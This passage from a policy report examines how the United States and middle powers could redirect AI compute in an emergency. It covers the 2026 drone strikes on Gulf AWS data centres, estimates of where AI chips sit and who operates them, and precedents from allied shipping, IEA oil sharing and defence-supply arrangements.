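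If it did, a private hub would help the United States most. American officials could fill it with government-owned chips and decide what to run, so they would not need a redirection order. But they would have to buy the chips before the crisis, and they could keep those chips in Virginia just as easily.

The other two categories are designed mainly to settle whose law governs customers' data. A US court might be able to demand a customer's files from a virtual hub, but that is very different from making the provider clear the customer's work off the machines. Even in an extended hub under American law, it is doubtful that a rated order would be binding, so the two governments would need to write emergency use into their agreement.

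### The strikes of 1 March 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their attack on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities in the UAE and Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

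AWS first said that "objects" had hit a data center in the UAE, causing sparks and fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. By early on 3 March it had confirmed that drones had directly struck two UAE sites and that another had hit near a facility in Bahrain, as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some places water used to fight the fires caused further damage, according to the company's statement in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

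AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centers that can back each other up. A customer that spreads its work across two zones can usually keep running through a fire or power failure in one. The UAE region has three zones, and the drones disabled two at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated the standard backup plans. The third zone kept running, but some of its services degraded because they relied on the other two. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the outages affected banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery.

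Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026) reports that AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions. There seem to be no public figures on how many did so or where they moved it. The company warned in March that recovery would be slow, and in September its website still listed its services in the region as disrupted.

These were general cloud sites, and a customer with a recent copy of its data could restart an ordinary application on ordinary servers almost anywhere. A large AI cluster would be harder to replace. At 3 kilowatts a chip, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would hold about 64,000 chips, and few providers would have that many spare.

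According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The US military uses AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Claude, but it did not disclose whether the strikes affected its work.

Iran could give the same reason for attacking any Gulf site that accepted an American redirection order. In April its armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Before lending chips to Washington, the Emirati government would have to consider that doing so might provoke more drone attacks, even if the chips were used only to repair hospital software.

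### Building plans after the war

The UAE is still building data centers, but the war has changed where and how it builds them. The Straits Times reports that the first phase of the campus is going ahead with some added protection from air attack, but the rest will probably be spread across the country. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

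Spreading the sites out would reduce the damage from one strike and do little harm to the defensive work in the hospital case. It would do more harm to the training of a very large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

Saudi plans have also survived. In September the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that Humain was going ahead with more than 6 GW of data centers and hoped to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. Chip supply may be a more immediate worry than drones. Hancock says Gulf governments worry that turmoil at Nvidia, whose chief executive stepped down in November 2026, could make Washington slower to approve exports. Members of Congress are also trying to add new chip controls to the annual defence bill.

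### Added capacity or a dependency

Supporters of the Gulf projects argue that the United States needs more compute than it can easily build at home. The Middle East Institute describes a "compute marathon" with China, in which the country with the most capacity leads, and sees the Gulf as the main place to add it. Brookings cites obstacles to building in the United States, including grid connections that can take years, shortages of equipment and skilled workers, and a growing number of local moratoriums on new data centers. Gulf states have cheap energy, plenty of capital and governments that can approve a site quickly.

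So far, the record doesn't show that the Gulf builds faster than the United States. The Abu Dhabi campus will have taken about 19 months from announcement to its first 200 MW, if it meets its deadline. In 2024 xAI got 100,000 chips running in a former factory in Memphis in about four months. Brookings itself notes that the United States has one of the world's fastest rates of connecting data centers to power. The case for the Gulf is stronger on scale, since few places outside the United States and China could plausibly add 5 GW on one government's decision, but nobody will be able to test that for several years.

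Brookings argues that if American AI companies come to rely on Gulf sites, the hosts could use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute, and the United States would find it expensive to leave. Washington might also feel obliged to defend the sites in a war.

During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Saudi Arabia ordered Aramco, then mostly owned by American oil companies, to stop supplying the US armed forces. Aramco, whose wells, staff and future were all in Saudi Arabia, complied, and the US Navy had to find fuel elsewhere. A cloud company with a large site in Riyadh could face a similar order to drop a Pentagon contract. Unlike Aramco, it could move the Pentagon's work to another country over a cable, provided it had spare chips there.

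CSIS calls the relationship "asymmetric interdependence", in which the Gulf supplies energy and money while the United States supplies technology the Gulf can't easily replace. The UAE also has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States, according to the Federal Register, and American courts and sanctions could reach much of it. With only a few hundred megawatts at stake, an Emirati threat to switch off American tenants would probably hurt the UAE more than the tenants. If 5 GW were at stake and American companies had no spare capacity at home, they would have much more to lose.

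Diplomacy can do less about the physical danger. Brookings notes that no agreement with a host can guarantee a site's safety, and that air defences may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones. The sites also depend on a few cable routes. In 2024, damage to four cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to CSIS. Software repairs are small enough to send over whatever links remained, but customers who needed fast, constant connections would suffer.

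How much Washington could rely on the Gulf in the hospital case would therefore depend heavily on who was behind the attack. If it came from criminals or uncontrolled AI agents, the UAE would have little to fear from helping, and an American tenant in Abu Dhabi could probably start work within a day or two. If it came from Iran, the chips in Abu Dhabi would be within range of Iranian drones.

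## How much AI compute an emergency order could reach

If the United States lost every data center its companies run abroad, it would still have most of its AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. That leaves about 18% for everywhere else, including Ireland, Norway and the Gulf. A country that rents most of its compute from foreign companies is much more vulnerable to losing access to it.

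To compare countries, we can treat all the world's AI compute as 100 units. Researchers usually measure compute in H100 equivalents, after an Nvidia chip from 2022. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest AI data centers running or under construction in July 2026 represented about 12 million H100 equivalents, or 27% of the world's AI compute. The world total would then be about 44 million, and one unit would be about 440,000. These numbers go out of date quickly. Earlier in the year, Stanford HAI (2026) put the total at 17.1 million in its *AI Index Report 2026* and reported that it had been more than tripling every year.

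### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's newest estimate relies mostly on customs records. The Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that this works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most cross a border on the way to a data center. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. The American share is growing, and reached 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026.

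Customs records show where chips were declared, which isn't always where they ended up. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference. Some of the 18 units that seem to be outside both the United States and China may therefore be in China. The estimate also adds up purchases since 2022, so it may include chips that companies have since retired.

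An older dataset gives a different split. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China had 15%. Those figures come from a list of individual clusters that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The list covers only about 10–20% of the world's cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, a website that uses the data. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the list's Chinese figures as lower bounds because little is public about computing in China. The customs estimate is probably the better guide to where chips are, since it tries to follow all of them and doesn't depend on company announcements.

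The market research firm Synergy Research Group measures something broader, the electrical capacity of the large data centers that 21 leading cloud and internet companies operate. Its *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* puts the American share at 55% in the third quarter of 2025, up from 52% three years earlier. Its *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* puts the American share at 54% at the end of 2024, with Europe and China each having about a third of the rest, or about 15% of the total.

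Synergy's figures are less useful for measuring AI compute, because they count a megawatt used to store photos the same as a megawatt used to run AI chips. They also leave out more than half of the world's data center capacity. Oladimeji (2026), in *Hyperscalers Make Up Nearly Half of Global Data Center Capacity*, reports that businesses' own server rooms make up 32% of the total and smaller sites that rent out space another 20%.

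Counting cloud regions can be even more misleading. In the October 2023 census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, China had 27 of the world's 101 cloud regions that offered GPUs, and the United States had 22. But eight of the nine regions that offered the H100, then the best chip for training, were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands.

### Who runs the sites outside the United States

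Richardson and colleagues catalogued 775 foreign projects and provide the best available figures on operators. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these were large and accounted for 48% of the total investment. Among projects reported to involve AI, American companies operated 27% by number and 56% by value. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5% of all the investment, and only about 1% of it was outside China.

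The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool, checked the sources by hand, and stopped collecting in the third quarter of 2024. They found projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. Few projects had published how many chips they used, so the researchers used investment as a rough substitute for compute. This is reasonable, but it overstates a site's compute if land or labour is expensive there.

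The dataset also includes planned sites, which can't run anything in an emergency. About 12% of projects had reported delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks, and in Ireland the figure was 27%. Lists of AI clusters also include planned sites. Epoch AI's list includes the later stages of the Abu Dhabi campus, planned for 2030, at a very rough 20 million H100 equivalents. On the July 2026 scale that would be 45 units, or two and a half times the 18 units outside the United States and China.

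The biggest gap in the data is who operates the projects. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of total investment, or for 25% of AI investment. American companies' share of AI investment is 56% if they run none of the unidentified AI projects and 81% if they run all of them. They account for about 75% of the AI investment whose operator is known, which would be a fair guess for the whole if the unidentified projects are similar. They may not be, since many could be local projects that attracted little press coverage.

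American companies had some role in 93% of the AI investment, as operators, owners, funders or suppliers of hardware. Washington can pressure all of these companies, but most of them can't reassign machines to new work, so 56% is the more useful figure for a redirection order.

Hawkins and colleagues compared location, ownership and chip design across nine cloud providers, which together have about 70% of the world market. As ITPro reported, they found that a handful of providers built most of the infrastructure and that one company supplied nearly all the chips. Their method can show that a country has many cloud data centers but owns none of them. However, it leaves out private clusters, some of which are among the largest in the world, so it can't show how much compute an emergency order could reach.

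The rest of the AI industry shows the same split between companies and territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records which ones each country holds. Swiss companies are linked to nine elements, but work done in Switzerland is linked to only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, but Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control.

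### How much American compute is abroad

We can use these figures to estimate how much of the United States' compute is in other countries, by multiplying the compute outside the United States and China by the share that American companies operate. Leaving out China is a simplification, but American companies run very little AI compute there.

| Measure | In the US | In China | Elsewhere | Run elsewhere by US companies | Share of US total that is abroad |
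|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI clusters, May 2025 | 75 | 15 | 10 | 5.6 | 7% |
| AI chips acquired since 2022 | 72 | 10 | 18 | 10.1 | 12% |
| Large data centers, late 2025 | 55 | 15 | 30 | 14.4 | 21% |

In the middle row, for example, American companies operate 56% of the 18 units elsewhere, or 10.1 units. Adding the 72 units at home brings their total to 82.1, of which 12% is abroad. The last row uses Richardson and colleagues' 48% for data centers of all kinds and assumes that China still had a third of the capacity outside the United States.

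The results differ mainly because ordinary cloud computing is more geographically spread out than AI computing. A bank in Frankfurt may want its records nearby for legal reasons and to avoid delays, so cloud companies build in many countries. Companies training large models care more about cheap power and a big site, and so far they have usually found them in the United States. The choice of operator share matters much less. Using 48% instead of 56% in the middle row would lower the result only from 12% to 11%.

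The share rises from 7% to 12% between the first two rows because an estimate that tries to cover every chip replaces a partial list of clusters, which probably missed many smaller foreign ones. The rise doesn't mean that American companies moved their chips abroad in 2025, and the share abroad actually seems to be falling. If the whole stock matched the purchases of early 2026, with 78 units in the United States and 10 in China, American companies would have about 8% of their compute abroad. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) also finds that only five of the world's 20 largest data center markets are outside the United States, down from seven two years ago. Dublin is the only one in Europe, and it has been falling in the ranking because of local limits on building.

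All three rows miss some nominal compute, because American companies also rent chips at sites that foreigners run. If American companies ran or rented every AI chip outside the United States and China, 18 of their 90 units would be abroad, so the share of American AI compute abroad is at most 20%. With Synergy's broader measure, the maximum is 35%.

Richardson and colleagues estimated that American legal reach covers 76% of the world's compute. They added the 54% located in the United States to 48% of the other 46%. But that 46% includes China, where American companies run far less than half the capacity. Leaving China out of the 46% lowers the total to about 69%. They warn that 76% could be too high, partly because data on China are scarce. Their figure for AI compute, 80%, is close to the 82 units in the table only because two errors roughly cancel out. It also includes China, which raises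 it, and it uses a location figure for all data centers, which understates how much AI compute is in the United States.

Ownership data make an American total of about 82 units believable. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other American companies, such as xAI and CoreWeave, own large clusters too. But the data don't record where each company keeps its chips, so they can't confirm how much of the compute is abroad.

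### China's chips abroad

China has more reason than the United States to use compute abroad, because American export controls limit what its companies can buy at home. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips accessed remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent out to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

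The Chinese government can seize smuggled chips because they are in China. Epoch AI estimates that they amounted to about 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If these estimates are about right, perhaps a fifth of the compute that Chinese companies use is abroad. Beijing could order Alibaba to change what it runs on rented machines in Southeast Asia. But the owner of those machines depends on American chips, so an American threat to its supply might be enough to end the rental.

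### From nominal to reachable compute

Reachable compute will be smaller than nominal compute, because an order can fail at several points. One way to estimate it is to sort the sites into groups, work out the figure for each group, and add up the results:

Reachable compute = the sum, over all groups, of *C* × *b* × *h* × *w*

Here *C* is the compute in the group, *b* is the share whose operator the government can bind, *h* is the chance that the host country allows the new work, and *w* is the chance that the site still has the power, staff and connections to do it. Strictly, *h* should cover only sites whose operator has agreed, and *w* only sites whose operator and host have both agreed. Otherwise the multiplication would count some failures twice.

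The table below applies this to the United States, using the customs-based figures. The 72 units at home and the 56% operator share come from the data. Everything else is an assumption, including the split of the 18 foreign units into 12 in allied countries and 6 elsewhere.

| Sites | *C* | *b* | *h* | *w* | Reachable compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, low case | 72 | 90% | 100% | 95% | 61.6 |
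| United States, high case | 72 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 71.3 |
| Allied hosts, low case | 12 | 56% | 40% | 90% | 2.4 |
| Allied hosts, high case | 12 | 56% | 90% | 95% | 5.7 |
| Other hosts, low case | 6 | 56% | 10% | 70% | 0.2 |
| Other hosts, high case | 6 | 56% | 60% | 90% | 1.8 |

The total is 64.2 units in the low case and 78.8 in the high case, or 78% to 96% of the 82.1 nominal units. In the low case, a tenth of the domestic compute escapes the order because it is in private clusters, perhaps under the exception for equipment that a company keeps for itself, and the attack on power companies shuts down some sites. Allied governments are also slow to agree because their own hospitals are under attack. In the high case, they agree readily.

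Foreign sites contribute 2.7 units in the low case and 7.6 in the high case. The uncertainty about sites at home is almost 10 units, nearly as much as everything American companies run abroad. A US official with limited time would therefore gain more by making sure that orders work in Virginia and Texas than by negotiating with a dozen host countries. The most urgent task might be keeping the Defense Production Act in force, because if it lapsed, *b* at home would drop to whatever companies volunteered.

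The 56% for foreign sites overstates the government's legal reach. It measures how much compute American companies operate, and although the government can put a lot of pressure on those companies, a rated order has no legal force abroad. If *b* covered only what current law compels, it would be close to zero for redirection outside the United States. The foreign contribution would then depend on the companies cooperating voluntarily or on Congress extending the law. Without either, the low case falls to the 61.6 units at home.

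A cut-off order would reach more compute. It needs neither the host's permission nor a working site, so *h* and *w* hardly matter. The United States could probably withdraw most of the 10.1 units that its companies run abroad from their current users, which is about 1.3 to 3.7 times as much as it could expect to put to new work.

With Synergy's figures, the same chances and the same two-to-one split between allies and others, the total would be between 51 and 65 units, of which foreign sites would supply between 3.8 and 10.8. Foreign cooperation therefore matters more if the emergency requires ordinary servers as well as AI chips, for example to restore the hospitals' own systems.

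These totals are averages over many ways a crisis could go, so the outcome in any one crisis could be quite different. A host with a 40% chance of agreeing delivers either nearly all of its chips or none. Hosts may also refuse together. In the Soviet pipeline dispute, the French, British, Italian and West German governments all opposed the American order, so a plan that treated their decisions as independent would have been far too optimistic. If the allies in the table always acted as a bloc, the average would stay the same, but in the low case there would be a 60% chance of getting nothing from any of them.

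### A middle power that rents abroad

The calculation is very different for a country that depends on foreign data centers. Suppose a middle power uses 10 units of compute, with 3 at home and 7 rented abroad, mostly in the United States. These numbers are invented because nobody publishes good data on how much compute each country's companies rent. Epoch AI notes that its figures track who owns chips, and that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use.

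If the chances at home are the same as in the American case, the government can expect to reach 2.6 of the 3 domestic units in the low case and 3.0 in the high case. It can reach the 7 rented units only through its own companies, which are the customers. For the low case, suppose it can bind half of them, with a 20% chance that the host allows the change and a 90% chance that the site works. The government can then expect to reach 0.6 of the rented units. If the three figures are 90%, 90% and 95%, it can expect to reach 5.4.

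The middle power can therefore reach between 3.2 and 8.4 of its 10 units. In the low case, the United States could count on at least three-quarters of its nominal compute, and the middle power on less than a third. Most of that difference comes from where the chips are, since the assumptions about domestic sites are the same for both countries.

The host country is likely to share the least compute when the crisis is most severe. If AI agents were attacking hospitals in both countries, the United States could place a rated order with the cloud company in Virginia, and the company might meet it by taking chips from its foreign customers. The middle power could not counter with an order of its own, so it would fail to redirect compute and might also lose what it was already using.

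This gives middle powers a reason to build at home, though foreign operators could weaken it. Under these assumptions, moving one unit from a foreign site to a domestic one raises its expected contribution from 0.09–0.77 units to 0.86–0.99. But a foreign company would often run the domestic site. In Richardson and colleagues' data, projects run by domestic companies made up only 19% of the investment in AI projects outside the United States, and in 26 countries projects run by American companies made up all of the investment whose operator was known. If engineers abroad control the machines, the middle power's *b* at home could be much lower than 90%.

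The balance looks unlikely to change soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that by 2031 Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI compute, China about 15% and all other countries except the United States about 11%. That would still leave the United States with more than two-thirds.

### Reach and spare capacity

These figures count chips in use as well as idle ones, so a government that can lawfully reach 64 units would still have to take most of them from existing users. Epoch AI points out that customers other than the leading AI laboratories use most of the world's AI compute, for everything from online advertising to drug research. Redirecting a large part of it would interrupt much of that work, including some that the country needs in an emergency.

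The defenders in the hospital case need much less. Epoch AI counts an Nvidia GB200, a newer chip, as about two and a half H100s, so five thousand of them would equal 12,500 H100s, or about 0.03 units. The United States could reach two thousand times that amount at home in the low case, and even the middle power could reach about a hundred times as much. Total capacity therefore hardly matters for a job of this size, and the harder part is finding suitable chips and clearing them quickly.

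The total would matter in a larger emergency, such as one in which governments had only a few weeks to check and repair most of the software their economies depend on. If that took 5 units, or about 2.2 million H100 equivalents, the United States could supply them from its own territory. The middle power could supply them alone in the high case, but in the low case it would be almost 2 units short and would need to borrow from its allies.

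## How allies have shared ships, oil and defence supplies

Countries have depended on their allies for scarce resources before, as a middle power might if it ran short of compute in a crisis. Allied governments shared merchant ships in both world wars, and since the 1970s they have had a treaty for sharing oil. The United States and many of its partners also have a system for asking each other's companies to deliver defence supplies early. These arrangements differ a good deal in how quickly they worked and how much control each government gave up.

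### Merchant ships in two world wars

In 1917 German submarines sank merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them. Britain, France and Italy needed the remaining ships for food and coal, while the United States, which had entered the war in April, needed them to carry an army to France. Each government decided how to use its own ships, and nobody was weighing Italy's need for coal against America's need to move troops.

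At a conference in Paris in December 1917, the Allies agreed to create a common shipping body. Officials meeting in London on 15 February 1918 were still working out how to set it up, according to Fondation Jean Monnet's *Minutes of meeting held at the Foreign Office* (1918). The resulting Allied Maritime Transport Council first met in March, more than three and a half years after the war began and eight months before it ended.

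The Council's members were French, Italian and British ministers and an American shipping official. Page, the US ambassador in London, described the arrangement in a telegram, *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*. The ministers would meet about once a month, and a permanent staff in London, with a representative from each country, would do the daily work. The four governments would tell each other what ships they had and what they planned to import. They would then cut their import plans to fit the available shipping space and give priority to the most urgent cargoes. But each nation would still manage the ships it controlled, so the Council could not order ships to sail.

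Allies could save a lot of shipping by coordinating supplies. When Italy ran short of coal in early 1918, France sent some from its southern mines by rail, and Britain replaced the French coal with shipments across the Channel. This replaced a long and dangerous voyage to Italy with a short one. Each government had to give orders only to its own ships and railways.

Members mostly cooperated, though the United States was slow to let others examine its plans. In August 1918 the Allies asked it to submit its import programmes for general review, and it agreed at a meeting that ended on 2 October, less than six weeks before the armistice. According to U.S. State Department records, the same meeting gave the American army more ships at the expense of European imports. The European governments accepted this loss at home for a common purpose, though no one had the power to force them.

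In the Second World War the United States and Britain organised themselves faster. They announced the Combined Shipping Adjustment Board on 26 January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor, though Britain had been at war for nearly two and a half years. Experience probably helped, since Arthur Salter, the secretary of the 1918 Council, led Britain's shipping mission in Washington and sat on the new board.

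The announcement pooled the two countries' shipping in principle, but each government still directed its own ships, as in 1918. This caused trouble within a year. In November 1942 President Roosevelt promised Churchill enough American ships to keep up British imports, without telling his own military chiefs, who were counting on the same ships for their operations. American help fell well short of the promise in early 1943 and caught up only later that year. The board could advise on such a conflict but had no ships of its own to settle it with.

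### The 1974 oil agreement

When Arab producers cut oil supplies during the 1973 war with Israel, the industrial countries failed to coordinate their response, and many sought oil on their own. In 1974 the United States called a conference that led to a treaty and a new organisation in Paris, the International Energy Agency (IEA).

On paper, the treaty went much further than the shipping boards. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, as published by Likumi.lv, first required members to hold enough emergency reserves to replace 60 days of net oil imports, and later 90 days. If the group loses at least 7% of its normal supply, every member must cut its consumption by 7% and the members must share the remaining oil. At a 12% loss, the required cut rises to 10%. A single member that loses more than 7% can also claim help from the others, but it must absorb the first 7% itself.

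The treaty uses a formula to decide who owes oil to whom:

Supply right = permitted consumption − the member's share of the reserves to be used

Suppose the group has two members, A and B, that each normally use 100 barrels of oil a day. A produces half of its oil and imports the rest, while B imports everything. B loses 20 barrels a day, or 10% of the group's supply. Both members must cut consumption to 93 barrels, so together they may use 186, but only 180 are arriving. The other 6 must come from reserves. B's reserve duty is twice as large as A's because it imports twice as much, so B draws 4 barrels a day and A draws 2. That gives A a right to 91 barrels of new supply and B a right to 89. Since A is receiving 100 and B only 80, A must send B 9 barrels a day.

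The formula also discourages cheating because it assumes that every member has the reserves it promised. If B's tanks were empty, B would go without those 4 barrels. The treaty has no other formal penalties, according to the IEA's own history.

The founders wanted sharing to begin without a political argument, so the agency's permanent staff decide whether the loss has reached 7%. Sharing then goes ahead unless about three-quarters of the members vote to stop it. The full procedure can take up to 24 days, though the members can shorten it if they all agree.

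### Why members release stocks instead

The IEA has never used this system for a real shortage. In 1998, the US Department of Energy said in its *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* that nothing had ever triggered it. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six collective actions since 1974, all of which relied mainly on members putting their own emergency stocks on the market.

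One reason is that a crisis can do great damage without reaching the trigger. During the oil crisis of 1979–81, after the Iranian revolution, the group's loss of oil never came close to the 7% trigger, but the price of oil doubled within a year. In March 1979 members agreed to cut their combined demand by about 5%, but they didn't set a target for each country, which made it hard to hold any of them responsible for the result.

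Sweden did pass the 7% threshold for a single country that spring and asked the IEA to begin sharing, the only formal request in the agency's first twenty years. The other members did not give the request enough support and asked the staff to investigate the causes of the shortage. The staff blamed a severe winter, Swedish price controls and technical problems with Soviet deliveries, among other things. Several oil companies said they were willing to help, and the shortage eased before the members had to decide. Although the treaty set an exact numerical trigger, Sweden still faced an argument over whether its shortage was the kind the treaty was meant to cover.

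The system was also cumbersome. The IEA tested it seven times between 1976 and 1992, and each test took many weeks, according to the OECD's *Compendium of International Organisations' Practices*. A stock release is much simpler because each government sells its own oil and the market determines where it goes. Governments don't have to work out how much oil one country owes another or persuade their voters to send it.

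At American urging, the IEA adopted a plan for coordinated stock releases in 1984. Its members used this approach in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, when they planned to make 2.5 million barrels a day available. Unlike in 1979, they set out what each country would do. In 1995 they agreed to consider coordinated stock releases before sharing oil.

American law took longer to change. Competing oil companies risk antitrust and breach-of-contract claims if they plan supplies together. Congress gave them a defence against such claims in 1975, but it covered only the sharing system, so during the Gulf crisis the IEA could not ask American companies for their views on the stock release plan it was preparing. Congress extended the defence to such plans in 1998. Another part of the same law still lets the government direct American oil to other members only after the formal sharing system has begun, according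 to OpenJurist's *Authorities With Respect to International Energy Program*.

### The 2026 stock release

The war with Iran has been the hardest test of stock releases. The war soon cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their usual level. IEA members met on 10 March and agreed unanimously the next day, 11 days after the war began, to release 400 million barrels, the most ever, according to the IEA (2026). The release was also partly an American initiative, since the Department of Energy's *United States to Release 172 Million Barrels of Oil* (2026) says the members agreed to a request from President Trump.

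The oil took much longer to arrive. According to a later IEA update (2026), members in Asia and Oceania made their stocks available at once, but those in Europe and the Americas planned to start only at the end of March. The United States expected to need about 120 days to deliver its 172 million barrels, according to Bloomberg's *US to Release 172 Million Barrels of Oil for IEA Relief Plan* (2026). Xinhua's *325 mln barrels of oil released from strategic reserves* (2026) reports that members had released 325 million barrels by early October. That averages about 1.6 million barrels a day, compared with the 20 million that passed through the strait each day in 2025.

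Compliance was good but uneven. Thirty of the 32 members pledged a total of 426 million barrels, according to a list published by the IEA (2026). In principle each member contributes in proportion to its oil consumption, but Japan offered four times as much as Germany although it uses less than twice as much oil. Canada has no duty to hold stocks because it exports more oil than it imports, so it pledged extra production instead. Ireland, a neutral country, pledged 1.7 million barrels. Some members later released more than they had promised, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026).

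Cooperation between allies came under strain in the autumn, when diesel prices reached records in many countries. Trump warned that he might ban American diesel exports unless other countries put more on the market. On 2 October the G7 agreed to release up to 100 million barrels of diesel and other oil. Hürriyet Daily News noted that the G7 did not say whether this included the 75 million barrels still outstanding from March. Five days later the IEA agreed to speed up its releases and put diesel first, but analysts and some governments doubted that its figure of about 100 million barrels was all new oil, according to *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026). In mid-November the agency said members would draw about 71 million barrels, with releases running until February, according to a Reuters report in Al Bayan.

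The world's best-organised sharing system took most of a year to deliver supplies, although its members needed only a day to agree. Computing time could be delivered much faster once a government had agreed to lend it, because it needs no tankers or pipelines.

But a government can't stockpile computing time, because the hours a chip sits idle can't be used later. To lend 5,000 chips for 90 days, a country needs 5,000 that are idle or doing work it is prepared to interrupt. As with shipping, the lender usually has to give up something it is already using. It does get its chips back afterwards, whereas oil is used up.

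An IEA member may count oil held in another country towards its 90-day reserve requirement only if the two governments have an agreement guaranteeing access during a crisis. If planners applied the same rule to compute, the United States could not count its companies' chips in Abu Dhabi, because no published agreement guarantees access to them in a crisis.

### Requests to a partner's defence industry

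Under security of supply arrangements, two defence ministries help each other get priority from their suppliers. These arrangements are more modest than the oil treaty, but they are the closest existing model for a request to a particular company. An official can make a request whenever an important contract is running late, and the partners don't have to declare an emergency or prove a shortage of a given size.

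Suppose the Pentagon has hired a Norwegian company to run defensive models for the hospitals, and the company says it cannot start for three weeks. The Pentagon can't use a rated order in Norway, but it can ask the Norwegian defence ministry for help, and the ministry can ask the company to move the job forward. An American contractor that had placed the order would take the problem to the Pentagon first. In either case the work must fall under a Defense Department contract or order, so a hospital could not use this route on its own.

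A foreign company's cooperation is usually voluntary. Under some arrangements, including those with South Korea and India, the partner government agrees to draw up a code of conduct for its defence industry. Companies that sign it promise to make every reasonable effort to give American orders priority. A company might sign because it wants more Pentagon business, or because it hopes for similar treatment from its own American suppliers.

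The current regulation, in the eCFR, names 16 partners: Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Canada has its own section because its defence industry is closely tied to the American one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) listed only six partners, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added nine, including Norway and Japan. The regulation refers readers to the Pentagon for the latest list. India, which is not among the 16, signed an arrangement in August 2024, just as the new rule took effect.

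The regulation's partners do not include Ireland, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, France or Germany. The system therefore covers the Nordic AI sites but not the Gulf campuses or Dublin's cloud data centres. The Pentagon could still ask the Irish or Emirati government for help, but the two sides would have to work out the procedure during the crisis.

#### How foreign governments get American priority

The path in the other direction is open to more countries and has more legal force, because it can end in a rated order that an American supplier must obey. For a military purchase, a foreign government sponsors a request to the Pentagon, which passes approved requests to the Commerce Department. Canadian buyers go through their own government's procurement department, which can forward requests to Commerce.

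If the request is for protecting or restoring critical infrastructure, the applicant sends a form to Commerce and asks FEMA to find that the programme serves American national defense. FEMA can make that finding because the legal definition of national defense includes helping any foreign nation with its critical infrastructure.

A country can use the infrastructure route without a security of supply arrangement. If the same AI agents attacked Irish hospitals, the Irish health service could apply for a priority rating on computing time in Virginia. A middle power with most of its rented compute in the United States could apply too, and this might be its best legal way to keep or regain chips there.

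American officials can still refuse a request, and they would probably serve American hospitals first if those hospitals needed the same chips. The applicant must show that its need is urgent and that it has made a reasonable effort to solve the problem itself. These sections of the regulation set no deadline for the departments to reply, which could be a serious weakness in an attack that spreads within hours.

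#### Whether this could work for cloud services

A foreign government could probably use these procedures to request cloud computing, since American priority ratings cover services. The regulation gives computers as an example of equipment for which someone might need special authority. A partner ministry could also ask one of its own cloud companies to give the Pentagon's work priority.

Governments rarely publish individual requests, so it is hard to find out whether anyone has tried. The system developed around weapons and their parts, where delays usually last weeks or months. A defence ministry's contact for missile components may not know whom to call at a cloud company, and the company may never have signed a code of conduct.

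The Pentagon could go straight to Microsoft at Narvik, but a request through the Norwegian ministry would still help keep the building powered and staffed. The Norwegian government would also learn from the request what the Americans were doing. If the ministry passed it on, Norway would find it hard to object to the work later.

### What made sharing fast

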